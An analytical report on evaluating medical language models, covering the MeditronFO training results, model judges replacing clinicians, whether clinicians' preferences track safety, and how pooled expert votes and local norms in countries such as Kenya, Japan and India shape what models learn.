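The adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers at the same rate. Apertus-70B's answers averaged 3,250 characters before training, so it lost 3.7 points. After training they averaged 5,061 characters, so it lost 9.0 points. The adjustment therefore reduces its gain from almost 10 points to 4.6, and turns the apparent gains of EuroLLM-22B and Gemma 3 into losses.

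Some of the remaining improvement is in conduct that matters to patients, with the largest gains in emergency referrals, asking for missing context and questions about global health. The panel's demand for detailed cases apparently did not teach the models to expect every fact in advance. However, communication quality fell in four of the six models. Knowledge improved less consistently. The average score on four multiple-choice tests rose by about 3 to 5 points for three models and hardly changed for the others.

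Five of the six models became worse at following instructions, and Apertus-8B lost 31 points. Part of the decline seems to come from copying gpt-oss-120b's style. When the team instead used answers from Qwen3.8-27B, another general-purpose model, the two Apertus models lost about a third less.

MedGemma shows that medical training doesn't have to do so much damage. It scored 73.4 for following instructions, only slightly below Gemma 3. It also gained 7.3 points on the multiple-choice tests, while the MeditronFO version of Gemma gained 0.6. Google has not published MedGemma's training data, so outsiders cannot tell what made the difference.

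EPFL announced that every MeditronFO model had outperformed its starting model. The announcement used figures from the first version of the study, which LiGHT Lab's *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) summarises. In the revised results, training clearly helped both Apertus models and OLMo-2 with medical questions, but the benefit to the other three models depends on the test and on whether longer answers deserve credit.

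### Replacing the clinicians with model judges

Clinicians do not have time to compare every new model, so the team built AutoMOOVE, which uses language models to make the comparisons. Three model judges each read two answers to each of 516 clinician-written cases and choose the better one or call a tie. Each judge compares the answers in both orders, and its verdict counts as a tie if it changes with the order. The majority verdict decides each case, and a tie again counts as half a win.

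The MeditronFO version of Apertus-70B had a win rate of 89.7% against its starting model. Longer answers explain little of this result, because its answers were only moderately longer and its win rate with one of the judges, Gemma-4-31B, was still 85.8% when both answers were similar in length. Four of the other models also beat their starting models, with win rates between 59.2% and 81.9%.

EuroLLM-9B's overall result was even only because its judges disagreed, giving it win rates of 34%, 51% and 71%. A team using only one judge could have reported a clear failure or a clear success. The MeditronFO version of Gemma had a win rate of 57.1% against MedGemma, though one of the three judges found no clear difference.

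To test whether the judges choose as clinicians do, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used earlier comparisons from MOOVE. At least two clinicians had reviewed each of 1,325 pairs of answers, and all the reviewers had made the same choice on 576 of them. On those 576 pairs, the three judges' majority verdict agreed moderately with the clinicians' choice (kappa = 0.56).

These were the easier cases, though. On all 1,325 pairs, Gemma-4-31B's kappa with the clinicians' most common choice was 0.36. Individual clinicians did slightly worse, at 0.31, when the team compared each one with the others who had reviewed the same pair. The judge therefore predicts the group's opinion roughly as well as one more clinician would, but that is not a high standard. Only three of the pairs included an answer from a MeditronFO model, so the check also provides little evidence of how well the judges assess these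 models.

AutoMOOVE is weakest on safety. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, kappa with the clinicians was between 0.57 and 0.61 for the other four criteria, such as clinical soundness and fit with the setting, but only 0.31 for safety. Kappa between two clinicians was about the same for safety, but this comparison favours the judge because its 0.31 comes from pairs on which the clinicians were unanimous. Against each clinician's separate review, the judge's kappa for safety was 0.20.

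This may be partly because many pairs contain two equally safe answers. The judge called more ties on safety than on any other criterion, and kappa can be low when most verdicts are the same. But a hospital would most want help with the pairs in which one answer is more dangerous. The same judge gave Apertus-70B's MeditronFO version a 74.7% win rate on safety, which is weak evidence that clinicians would consider it safer than its starting model.

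### How much came from the clinicians

Clinicians contributed at several stages of MeditronFO's development, and EPFL says they took part throughout, from curating the data to validating the answers. But little of what the models learned came directly from them. The 24,043 difficult cases make up 4.5% of the training set, and gpt-oss-120b wrote them by imitating clinicians' cases. The team kept the clinicians' own cases for testing. It used their choices between answers only to check the AutoMOOVE judges, whereas the CHUV project trained on clinicians' preferences.

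The team also trained versions of both Apertus models without some of the data. Without the imitated cases, Apertus-70B's HealthBench score fell from 49.3 to 48.3, and its win rate, as judged by Gemma-4-31B alone, fell from 89.1% to 88.1%. The change in win rate could easily be due to chance. The change in HealthBench score is small, and two training runs with the same recipe sometimes differed by more than half a point. The cases seemed to matter more to Apertus-8B, whose average win rate across the five criteria fell from 65.8% to 58.6% without them.

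A more revealing version left out all the model-written questions. This removed nearly all of the panel's influence, since the clinicians had worked on the prompts that produced those questions. Gemma-4-31B again judged the win rates:

| Training data | Apertus-70B HealthBench | Apertus-70B win rate | Apertus-8B HealthBench | Apertus-8B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 49.3 | 89.1% | 42.1 | 75.3% |
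| Public questions only | 49.1 | 84.6% | 41.5 | 65.7% |

The new questions therefore added almost nothing to the HealthBench scores, but they did make the judge prefer the models' answers more often. Even that gain may not be due to the clinicians, because the models trained on public questions alone had less than a quarter as many training steps, which could explain some of the difference.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from gpt-oss-120b's answers to questions that were already public. With the same grader, gpt-oss-120b scored 59.9 on HealthBench, higher than any of the MeditronFO models. A hospital with the hardware to run it might get better answers by using it directly. The best reason to choose MeditronFO is that outsiders can inspect its training, but they can't fully trace the habits it learned from gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI has not published the data behind that model.

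The panel's advice may still have helped, despite these results. The team did not test it directly by training a model with the original prompts, and neither HealthBench nor AutoMOOVE was built to detect the changes the panel wanted. If narrowing the instruction about "outdated" treatments helped, the benefit should appear in cases from clinics where the newest drugs are unavailable. Comparing the two sets of prompts on such cases would be fairly quick, since training Apertus-8B took less than an hour on eight processors.

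The developers do not yet intend MeditronFO for clinical use. According to EPFL, Hartley's laboratory is preparing trials called MED.USE at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania. The trials will examine whether clinicians follow or reject AI recommendations in real care, and how those decisions affect patients.

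## Whether experts' preferences match their profession's norms

Lausanne University Hospital trained its Meditron model on its clinicians' choices between answers, and the MeditronFO team used similar choices to check its model judges. There are good reasons to doubt both teams' assumption that the answer experts prefer is the one that better meets their profession's norms. A norm usually sets a minimum, and the better of two answers can still fall below it and be dangerous. If both answers are acceptable, an expert may choose by taste. An expert reading quickly can also miss a mistake in a confident, well-organised answer.

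In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan and colleagues tested the assumption on 26,804 blind comparisons from MOOVE, where clinicians choose between two answers and also rate each from −2 to +2. They compared each choice with the same clinician's ratings and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for safety. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, a workshop version of the study by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 comparisons. The data support a weaker claim than the titles suggest.

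### One comparison, worked through

Suppose a doctor asks about a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant and has a headache and swollen hands. Answer A is long and well organised, and recommends checking her blood pressure that day. Answer B is brief and recommends the same check, but also says that she should go straight to hospital if her vision blurs. A clinician prefers A and gives these ratings (the case is invented):

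| Criterion | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Accuracy | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Clarity | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Completeness | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Elhassan and colleagues subtract the rejected answer's rating from the chosen answer's rating. Their "safety contradiction rate" is the share of votes where the difference is negative, as it is here for harmlessness. Their "safety non-informativeness rate" is the share where the difference is zero or negative, so this vote counts towards it for both harmlessness and accuracy. They count any rating of −1 or −2 as a failure, so neither answer here is a failure, even though the clinician chose the less safe one.

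### Clinicians usually chose the safer answer

Only 5,168 of the comparisons, about a fifth, had all the ratings this analysis needed. On harmlessness, the non-informativeness rate was 46.0% and the contradiction rate 4.0%. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of ties:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Same rating | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
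| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When a clinician rated the two answers differently for harmlessness, the chosen answer was the safer one 93% of the time (54 out of 58). The equivalent figure for accuracy was 97%. Many of the tied ratings were probably between two acceptable answers, in which case choosing the clearer one breaks no norm. But some may have been between two dangerous answers, and the published rates do not distinguish between these two kinds of tie.

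The 93% is probably too high, because the same person made the choice and gave the ratings. Someone who likes an answer overall may rate everything about it more generously, including its safety. A stricter test would have a second clinician rate the safety of each answer without knowing which one the first had chosen.

If a developer used these votes for preference tuning, about 13 pairs would train the model to be less harmful for every pair that trained it to be more harmful. The tied pairs, more than two-fifths of the total, would give no signal about harmlessness, but they would still reward whatever else made the clinician choose one answer, such as its length or layout. The model could therefore learn a good deal of style from these votes.

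### Length, clarity and completeness

To find out what else influenced the choices, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict each vote from different sets of features. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features are no better than guessing and approaches 1 as prediction becomes perfect. The difference in accuracy and harmlessness ratings gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness, which they call the "surface signal", gave 0.588. All the features together gave 0.731.

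The gap between 0.588 and 0.551 is small, and the surface group has three features while the safety group has two. The groups also overlap heavily, since adding all the other features to the safety ratings raises the figure only from 0.551 to 0.731. Clear, complete answers were evidently often accurate and harmless too, or at least clinicians rated them that way.

Calling completeness a "surface" feature is also misleading. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions, so an incomplete answer can be dangerous. Clarity can matter just as much when a clinician has to find an urgent instruction quickly. Of the three features, only length is clearly superficial, and how much of the effect came from length alone cannot be determined from the grouped result.

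Refusing to answer and referring the patient onward explained almost nothing (0.0002). However, pattern-matching software found such behaviour in only a few per cent of answers, too few for a good test of whether clinicians punish caution.

Longer answers tended to win on both MOOVE and MedArena, a similar platform where clinicians put their own questions to two unnamed general-purpose models. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, analysed 1,571 of these clinicians' choices. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. But length no longer had a clear effect once the researchers accounted for formatting and for which model had written each answer. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely. Adjusting for style hardly changed the overall ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.96), although the top-ranked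 model fell to third.

Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of the MedArena choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. When the task was communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity, but clear language is part of doing that job properly. Again, it is hard to separate an expert's taste from a norm without knowing the task.

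A bigger worry is that many clinicians probably did not read both answers in full. Half of the MedArena evaluations took 55 seconds or less, but two answers of typical length come to about 8,000 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, which would take most people around five minutes to read. Some clinicians may have started reading while the text was still appearing, and experts can skim well. But if they did not read everything, a mistake late in an answer would have little effect on their vote, while bold text would still stand out.

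Doctors may also want something different when they have to send the answer themselves. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors answering patients' questions with a model's help, the doctors edited only 34 of 144 drafts, but their edits typically shortened them, from an average of 356 characters to 264. On a test platform, doctors can choose a longer answer without making a patient read it.

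Replacing clinicians with model judges does not solve the length problem. When Ansari and colleagues had models rank answers to real clinical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. This need not be bias, because longer answers often contain more useful advice. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, two models were told to answer the same cases concisely, normally or in detail. The detailed answers scored higher, but the instruction had changed their content as well as their length. Adjusting scores for length could therefore remove credit for a warning that the shorter answer left out.

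A useful check is to look separately at pairs of responses that are similar in length. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did this when comparing their version of Gemma 3 with MedGemma. According to one judge, their model's win rate fell from 52.8% to 48.1%, which put MedGemma nominally ahead. According to another, it fell only slightly, from 58.8% to 56.9%.

### Are the most popular models the most dangerous?

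Elhassan and colleagues also compared whole models. They used the Bradley-Terry method to turn the votes into a preference score for each model, which they compared with the share of the model's harmlessness ratings that were failures. In the table below, rank 1 means most preferred or fewest failures, and the last column is the squared difference between the two ranks.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Preference rank | Failure rank | Squared difference |
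|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 18.0% | 1 | 12 | 121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 6 | 9.5 | 12.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 9 | 11 | 4 |
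| Llama 3.3 Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 11 | 2 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 12 | 9.5 | 6.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 267.5, so for these 12 models:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 267.5) / (12 × (12² − 1)) = 1 − 1,605/1,716 ≈ 0.06

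Preference and safety are therefore almost unrelated in this table. The same calculation for accuracy failures gives 0.08. However, the paper reports a correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures. The table does not support this figure, whether the researchers used preference scores or rank numbers. With scores, it would mean that popular models failed much less often, which is the opposite of their argument. With rank numbers, it would mean that popular models failed much more often.

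Twelve models are also too few for a firm conclusion. The measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6. Leaving out one model, gpt-oss-120b, raises the measured correlation to 0.38, which makes popular models look somewhat safer. Keeping only the seven models that were not tested on heart tracings lowers it to −0.21.

The paper also goes too far when it says that some of the most preferred models had negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy. In its results table, no model has a negative average for harmlessness, and only Qwen-VL Max, which came ninth in preference, has one for accuracy.

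The paper's main example contrasts the clinicians' favourite model, gpt-oss-120b, which had 18.0% harmlessness failures, with a "more conservative" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had 7.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the clinicians' second favourite, and the preference scores imply that gpt-oss-120b would win only about 52% of direct comparisons between the two. Two almost equally popular models can therefore have very different failure rates, which is a good reason not to choose a model on popularity alone. The example does not show that clinicians reject cautious models. It may also matter to the MeditronFO team, since gpt-oss-120b wrote all of their training answers.

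Even that contrast is uncertain, because the models did not all face the same cases, and only some had to interpret heart tracings, which were exceptionally hard. Harmlessness failures also ranged from 22% to 50% when the researchers grouped the results by the length of the case or the answer, but no model in the table above exceeds 18%, so the two sets of figures can hardly come from the same ratings.

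The advice not to use a preference ranking as a safety ranking is still sound, because a hospital could not tell from the preference scores which of these models failed least. But the stronger claim that experts are drawn to dangerous models does not hold up.

### A preference that went against accuracy

A study of fertility treatment looks at first like a clearer case of experts preferring a worse model. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model on records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The cleaned dataset covered 8,201 patients. One version had only supervised fine-tuning. Another had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching the hospital's doctors on the type of infertility, the treatment, the hormone regimen and the starting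 dose.

The reinforcement-learning version averaged 77.1% accuracy on the first three of these decisions, slightly above the simpler version's 76.7%. But specialists who reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model was which rated the simpler version higher for its reasoning and the feasibility of its treatment plans. They chose its answer as the best in 51.2% of cases, the other model's in 26.2%, and the plan in the patient's record in the rest. Liu and colleagues called this an "alignment paradox", meaning that training had improved measured accuracy but reduced clinicians' trust.

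The journal version, by Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), is much more cautious. Under a different statistical analysis, the differences in marks for reasoning and feasibility were no longer significant (p = 0.07 and 0.06). The gain in accuracy was also uncertain. Of the three decisions averaged, the choice of treatment improved most, by 2.7 points, but this improvement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and accuracy on the hormone regimen fell by 1.3 points.

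There were only two reviewers, both co-authors of the study. One chose the simpler version over the reinforcement-learning version 77.5% of the time and the other 54%. Their weighted kappa was 0.05, close to chance agreement. This is partly because both rarely gave low marks, and 94% of their marks were within one point of each other. The overall preference for the simpler version may come largely from one reviewer.

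The specialists' marks for feasibility were almost unrelated to whether the plan matched the patient's record, which shows what one doctor at one hospital chose. Plans from the simpler version averaged 4.23 out of 5 when the hormone dose matched the record and 4.19 when it did not. The specialists may have overlooked wrong doses. But several regimens may suit the same patient, so a plan can differ from the record without breaching any norm.

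The reinforcement learning also rewarded only the final decisions, not the quality of the explanations. If fertility specialists expect a colleague to justify a plan, their preference for clearer reasoning may be closer to the norm than the accuracy score is. The study shows that the two measures can disagree, but not which one to trust. The specialists' liking for the models' answers also doesn't show that the models plan treatment better than doctors, because the records contained only the doctors' decisions. GPT-4o drafted the reasoning that accompanied them, and two specialists edited it.

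When one set of answers is much better, preference and accuracy can agree almost completely. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, three evaluators with different levels of experience compared physicians' answers with ChatGPT's. Each preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. They found factual errors in 6% to 17% of the physicians' answers and 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's. They agreed far more about which answers were better (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.94) than about which contained errors (0.49). So developers cannot use even a nearly unanimous preference to identify which sentences to correct.

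### What would make expert preferences safer to use

Elhassan and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting preference and safety separately. Asking about safety directly may also produce more consistent judgements. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), pairs of clinicians agreed more often on which answer was safer than on which they preferred overall. Preferences alone can be quite unreliable, as the moderate agreement among *ClinAlign*'s physicians showed. But separate ratings can be unreliable too. On MOOVE, clinicians agreed only moderately on safety and less on accuracy, so one clinician's rating is a weak basis for calling an answer safe.

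Failure rates directly count the bad answers that votes and averages can hide. If two models both give dangerous advice, one of them still wins the comparison, and a model with mostly excellent answers can have a good average despite a few terrible ones. However, a failure rate needs a large sample to be reliable. Llama 3.3 had no accuracy failures on MOOVE, but the 95% interval for its average accuracy rating ran from 1.01 to 2.32, beyond the highest possible rating of 2. That suggests it received very few ratings, so its lack of failures is weak evidence of accuracy.

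Results for each specialty are also useful, because a cardiology department would learn little from an average across all of them. Answers about heart tracings failed on accuracy or harmlessness 89.9% of the time, those in pathology 38.2%, and those in reproductive health 3.6%. Results for the smallest groups are less certain. General surgery had no failures in 41 answers, and the paper lists it among the "safe-haven" specialties, but a true failure rate of 7% could produce the same result. The figure for heart tracings is also hard to reconcile with the separate failure rates of the five models tested on them, which ranged from 35% to 53%.

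The most ambitious proposal is to adjust the ranking. If a clinician chose answer A but rated B higher on either harmlessness or accuracy, Elhassan and colleagues count the vote as a win for B. In the pregnancy example, B would win because of its warning about blurred vision. The adjustment moved several models up or down, but it is illogical when one answer is more accurate and the other less harmful, because the answer the clinician didn't choose always wins. The rule also treats a one-point difference between two good answers like the difference between a safe answer and a deadly one. And because a ranking only compares models with each other, the model at the top might not be safe enough to use.

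A rule closer to professional norms would set a minimum standard first. Clinicians would reject any answer that fails on harmlessness or accuracy, and preferences would count only among the remaining answers. MedArena already lets clinicians choose "neither", and one clinician commented that both models had misidentified the tissue change in a pathology image. MOOVE's ratings could also be used to identify answers that fail. For preference tuning, developers could drop every pair in which the chosen answer failed, so that the model is not trained to imitate dangerous advice just because the alternative was worse.

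A hospital could choose between models in the same way. It would give each model the same cases from the hospital's specialties and have clinicians check for dangerous answers before asking them which model they prefer. Reliably telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one takes roughly 430 answers from each model. Most hospitals couldn't review that many alone, so they would probably need to share cases and reviewers.

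## Whose norms the model learns

Hospitals that share reviewers also need a shared standard, but their doctors may not agree on one. A hospital in Lausanne can order tests that a rural clinic in Kenya cannot, and a surgeon may recommend an operation where a family doctor would wait. If developers train one model on all these doctors' judgements, some doctors will get a model that follows other doctors' norms.

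### How one group comes to speak for everyone

Developers mostly recruit clinicians they can reach and verify. On MedArena, Wu and colleagues verify American clinicians through a professional network or a national register. They also ask clinicians in other countries for credentials, but don't verify those credentials because each country issues them differently.

The choice of cases narrows the field further, because a Kenyan doctor's judgement about malaria cannot influence a model if nobody asks for it. Of the 388 medical benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, 88% included English, and most listed an American or Chinese institution first. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found malaria in 0.21% of benchmark questions and tuberculosis in 0.13%, although the two diseases kill more than 1.8 million people a year.

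Someone also has to choose which country's guidelines to use. For their Japanese version of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues replaced the American Heart Association's blood pressure stages with those of the Japanese hypertension society. Prompts can reflect a country's assumptions too, as the US-centred phrasing in MeditronFO's drafts did.

When experts disagree, the method used to settle the disagreement favours some of them. *ClinAlign* used the majority's choice, which favours the largest group. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues validated their model judges mainly on pairs where every clinician had agreed, which mostly leaves out the cases where norms are most likely to differ. Other teams have experts talk until they agree, but a junior doctor may well defer to a professor.

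### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose doctors often have to choose between two kinds of answer. Answer A recommends a scan, and answer B recommends treating the patient now and seeing her again in a week. Of these doctors, 70% work in well-equipped hospitals and choose A nine times in ten. The other 30% work in clinics without a scanner and choose A one time in ten. The developer pools the votes without recording where each doctor works, so the share for A is:

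0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66

Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's learned score is higher than B's by log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. A chatbot trained only to maximise that score will always give everyone A, because any lead makes A the better choice.

The usual penalty for diverging from the reference model hardly helps. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the odds that the chatbot gives A become exp(0.66/0.1), or more than 700 to 1. It would give A 66% of the time only if β were 1.

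Reproducing the doctors' overall split between A and B would not solve the problem. Giving A at random 66% of the time would match only 55% of their choices (0.66² + 0.34²). Always giving A would match 66% overall, but only 10% in the clinics. Giving A to hospitals and B to clinics would match 90%, but the developer did not record the information needed to do this.

The developer can't tell from the pooled figure that there are two groups, because it would also be 66% if every doctor were unsure and chose A about two times in three. To tell the difference, the developer has to know which votes came from the same doctor. If every doctor is unsure, one who has just chosen A has a 66% chance of choosing it again on a similar case. With two groups, the chance is 86%, because a doctor who has just chosen A probably works in a hospital.

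With three or more answers, the result can go against the majority. Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proves that standard preference learning combines the preferences of hidden groups by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an answer earns a point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60% of doctors rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A averages 1.2 points per doctor and B averages 1.4, so B wins even though most doctors prefer A.

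The majority could reverse this by pretending to like B least, which would cut B's average to 0.8. Hadfield-Menell concludes that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Future users have more reason to misreport than hired experts, because they will have to work with the resulting chatbot.

### Specialties and seniority

It is hard to say how often real specialties split like this. Borgohain and Mariathas sorted physician-marked HealthBench cases into 26 specialties and compared how often the physicians disagreed in each. Rates differed a little (20.8% in family medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology, for example), but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between specialties was significant after correction. Physicians also disagreed about as often on cases in their own specialty as on others.

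This is only weak evidence that specialties share norms. The data did not include each physician's specialty, so the researchers guessed it from the cases that physician had marked. Two specialties could also have the same rate of disagreement while taking opposite sides.

The same study does suggest that physicians have personal standards. In a further test, about half of the variation that the researchers had first attributed to the criteria depended on which physician was applying which criterion. Two physicians can therefore be equally strict overall but strict about different criteria. Some apparent conflicts between physicians may also arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. The researchers couldn't measure this because no physician marked the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline biopsies agreed with their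 own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

Results on seniority are similarly unclear. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), two clinicians at very different career stages compared answers to 38 cases and agreed with a kappa of 0.43, about the same as the physicians in *ClinAlign*. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the most experienced of the three evaluators found the most factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, but the least experienced found the second most. With only one person at each level, the differences could easily be due to the individuals rather than their seniority.

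*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) reports physicians' preferences by seniority and region. Fifty-two physicians ranked answers to patients' questions from GPT-4, Meta AI and doctors on Reddit from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). GPT-4's average rank was 1.59 among physicians in Africa and 1.55 among those in North America. Physicians with more than 15 years in practice also ranked it well above the Reddit doctors, at 1.75 against 2.62. But only nine physicians had that much experience and only one respondent worked in Europe, so the survey could have missed all but very large differences.

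### Different countries, different right answers

The clearest conflicts are between countries, because laws, prices and services differ even when the medicine is the same. Hisada and colleagues adapted a chest pain case and collected 54 answers to it from 18 models. None of the answers earned the points for the emergency number under the translated rubric, which listed Brazilian numbers, but 48 did under the Japanese rubric.

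*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S et al., 2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 questions and scored poorly, although local healthcare providers had rated several of the answers highly. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it suggested rohu, katla and pomfret, which are common in India, but the rubric required fish sold in America. It also lost points for not mentioning American law when it correctly said that Indian law allows breastfeeding in public.

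Local context excuses some lost points better than others. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier said that she was depressed, crying every day and sleeping badly, and asked for medicines or home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. Dey and colleagues reasonably object to a criterion that rewarded naming antidepressants, since the chatbot is not supposed to recommend medicines. But postpartum depression can be dangerous in any country, and home remedies are a poor first suggestion. Dey and colleagues do not count how many low scores came from American assumptions and how many from weak answers.

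### Kenya: general models in local clinics

General-purpose models can do well in a poorer setting when they are told the location. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) drew 507 cases from a collection written by 145 Kenyan nurses. Kenyan doctors and five models answered them, and six Kenyan family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

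OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 averaged 4.86 for attention to regional, cultural and resource factors, and the doctors averaged 4.33. The models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 for agreement with guidelines, compared with 2.86 for the doctors. MedGemma, the only medical model in the test, performed about as well as the general ones. The prompt described each model as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and instructed it to use local guidelines where appropriate, so the results do not show how the models would respond to a Kenyan nurse without it.

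The comparison with doctors is less fair. The doctors wrote by hand and could assume that a nurse knew the basics. Their median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have scored lower partly because they made sensible allowances for what patients can afford and which medicines are in stock.

Senior doctors also set the standard. The raters had 10 to 16 years' experience, while more than half of the doctors they rated had less than one. Pairs of raters agreed poorly to moderately (weighted kappas from −0.10 to 0.55), and when their scores differed by one point, the researchers kept the lower score. The answers were meant for nurses, but no nurses rated them, and a nurse with a queue of patients might prefer the doctor's 100-word answer.

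### What local adaptation added in Malaysia and Japan

*Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* (Ismail, Azman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that plays a patient so that Malaysian medical students can practise taking a history in Malay or English. GPT-5 used a template by clinical educators to write 63,250 exchanges, each with a doctor's question and a patient's reply. Specialists in nine fields reviewed 59,184 of them and rated the questions 4.52 out of 5 on average and the replies 4.58.

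Their comments show what local experts can add. They pointed out that Malaysian patients with chills usually say "seram sejuk", and that real patients tend to mention one symptom at a time, whereas the simulated ones explained too much. The simulated doctors asked about several symptoms in one question and forgot to ask about travel or work. One reply named "uric acid" as a medicine, though no such medicine exists.

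Few of these corrections seem to have reached the model. The team removed exchanges that scored 1 or 2 and did not use the comments to decide what to remove, so a stilted reply that scored 3 could stay in the training data. The published averages and spreads are possible only if at least 600 of the doctors' questions scored 1 or 2, but the team removed only 298 exchanges after the review. Either some low-scoring exchanges stayed in, or the published figures contain an error.

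The scores also varied with who gave them. The only cardiologist gave almost every exchange a 4, while the two haematologists averaged 4.94. The simulated heart patients may have been less convincing, or the cardiologist may have been stricter. Specialists who shared a field discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one score, and the team did not keep the original ratings.

A model judge scored the finished model 4.772 and its starting model 4.684 on 250 simulated patients kept out of training. The starting model had already been adapted to Malaysia, so this small gain does not measure the full value of local adaptation. No clinician or patient rated the finished model's replies. The data also left out Tamil and Mandarin, which some Malaysian patients speak, and the study involved no students.

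In the Japanese results, further training helped small models more than large ones. Versions of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 trained further in Japanese met 17 to 18 percentage points more of the Japan-specific criteria than the original. At 32 billion weights, the gain was 6 to 8 points. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained on Japanese medical material gained only 1.4 points, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a general-purpose model, still did best on these criteria, so a hospital that can use a leading general model may not need one trained for its country.

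### When patients and professionals want different things

The physicians in *ClinAlign* often chose differently from the original users, but that does not show who was right. A study in Bangalore, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026), gives a better idea of why the two groups differ. The researchers showed adults conversations between patients and chatbots about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and headaches. One chatbot followed guidelines, and the other recommended unnecessary treatments common in India, such as antibiotics for the cold.

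Of the first 100 people, 54% mostly chose the unnecessary treatment, which is too close to half to show a real preference. Among people with a degree, 64% mostly chose the guideline advice, compared with 28% of those without one. For another 100 people, the researchers added a short explanation to the guideline advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. In this group, 85% mostly chose the guideline advice.

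The patients had learned these expectations from their own doctors. One participant said, "My doctor always gives antibiotics for fever". A model trained on records of such consultations would probably learn the same habit. In this case the model should follow the written guideline instead, because overusing antibiotics also harms other people by encouraging resistant bacteria. Explaining the guideline seems to work much better than just stating it, but the rival chatbot offered no comparable explanation, so people may simply like being given reasons, including bad ones.

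Patients have a stronger claim when the issue is whether they understand the answer. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts rated physicians' answers 5 out of 5 for accuracy, while patients rated them 2.1 for comprehensibility and 2.5 for trust. Both groups could be right, because they rated different qualities. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study with ten laypeople and five physicians, found that the ChatGPT answers physicians thought more accurate were harder for laypeople to understand, though Gemini's more accurate answers were also more trusted.

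A kind tone can mislead people. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes came with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm. Patients also do not always favour the chatbot. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, patients rated specialists' answers about treatment above ChatGPT's (4.54 to 4.21), apparently because the specialists' answers were brief and focused.

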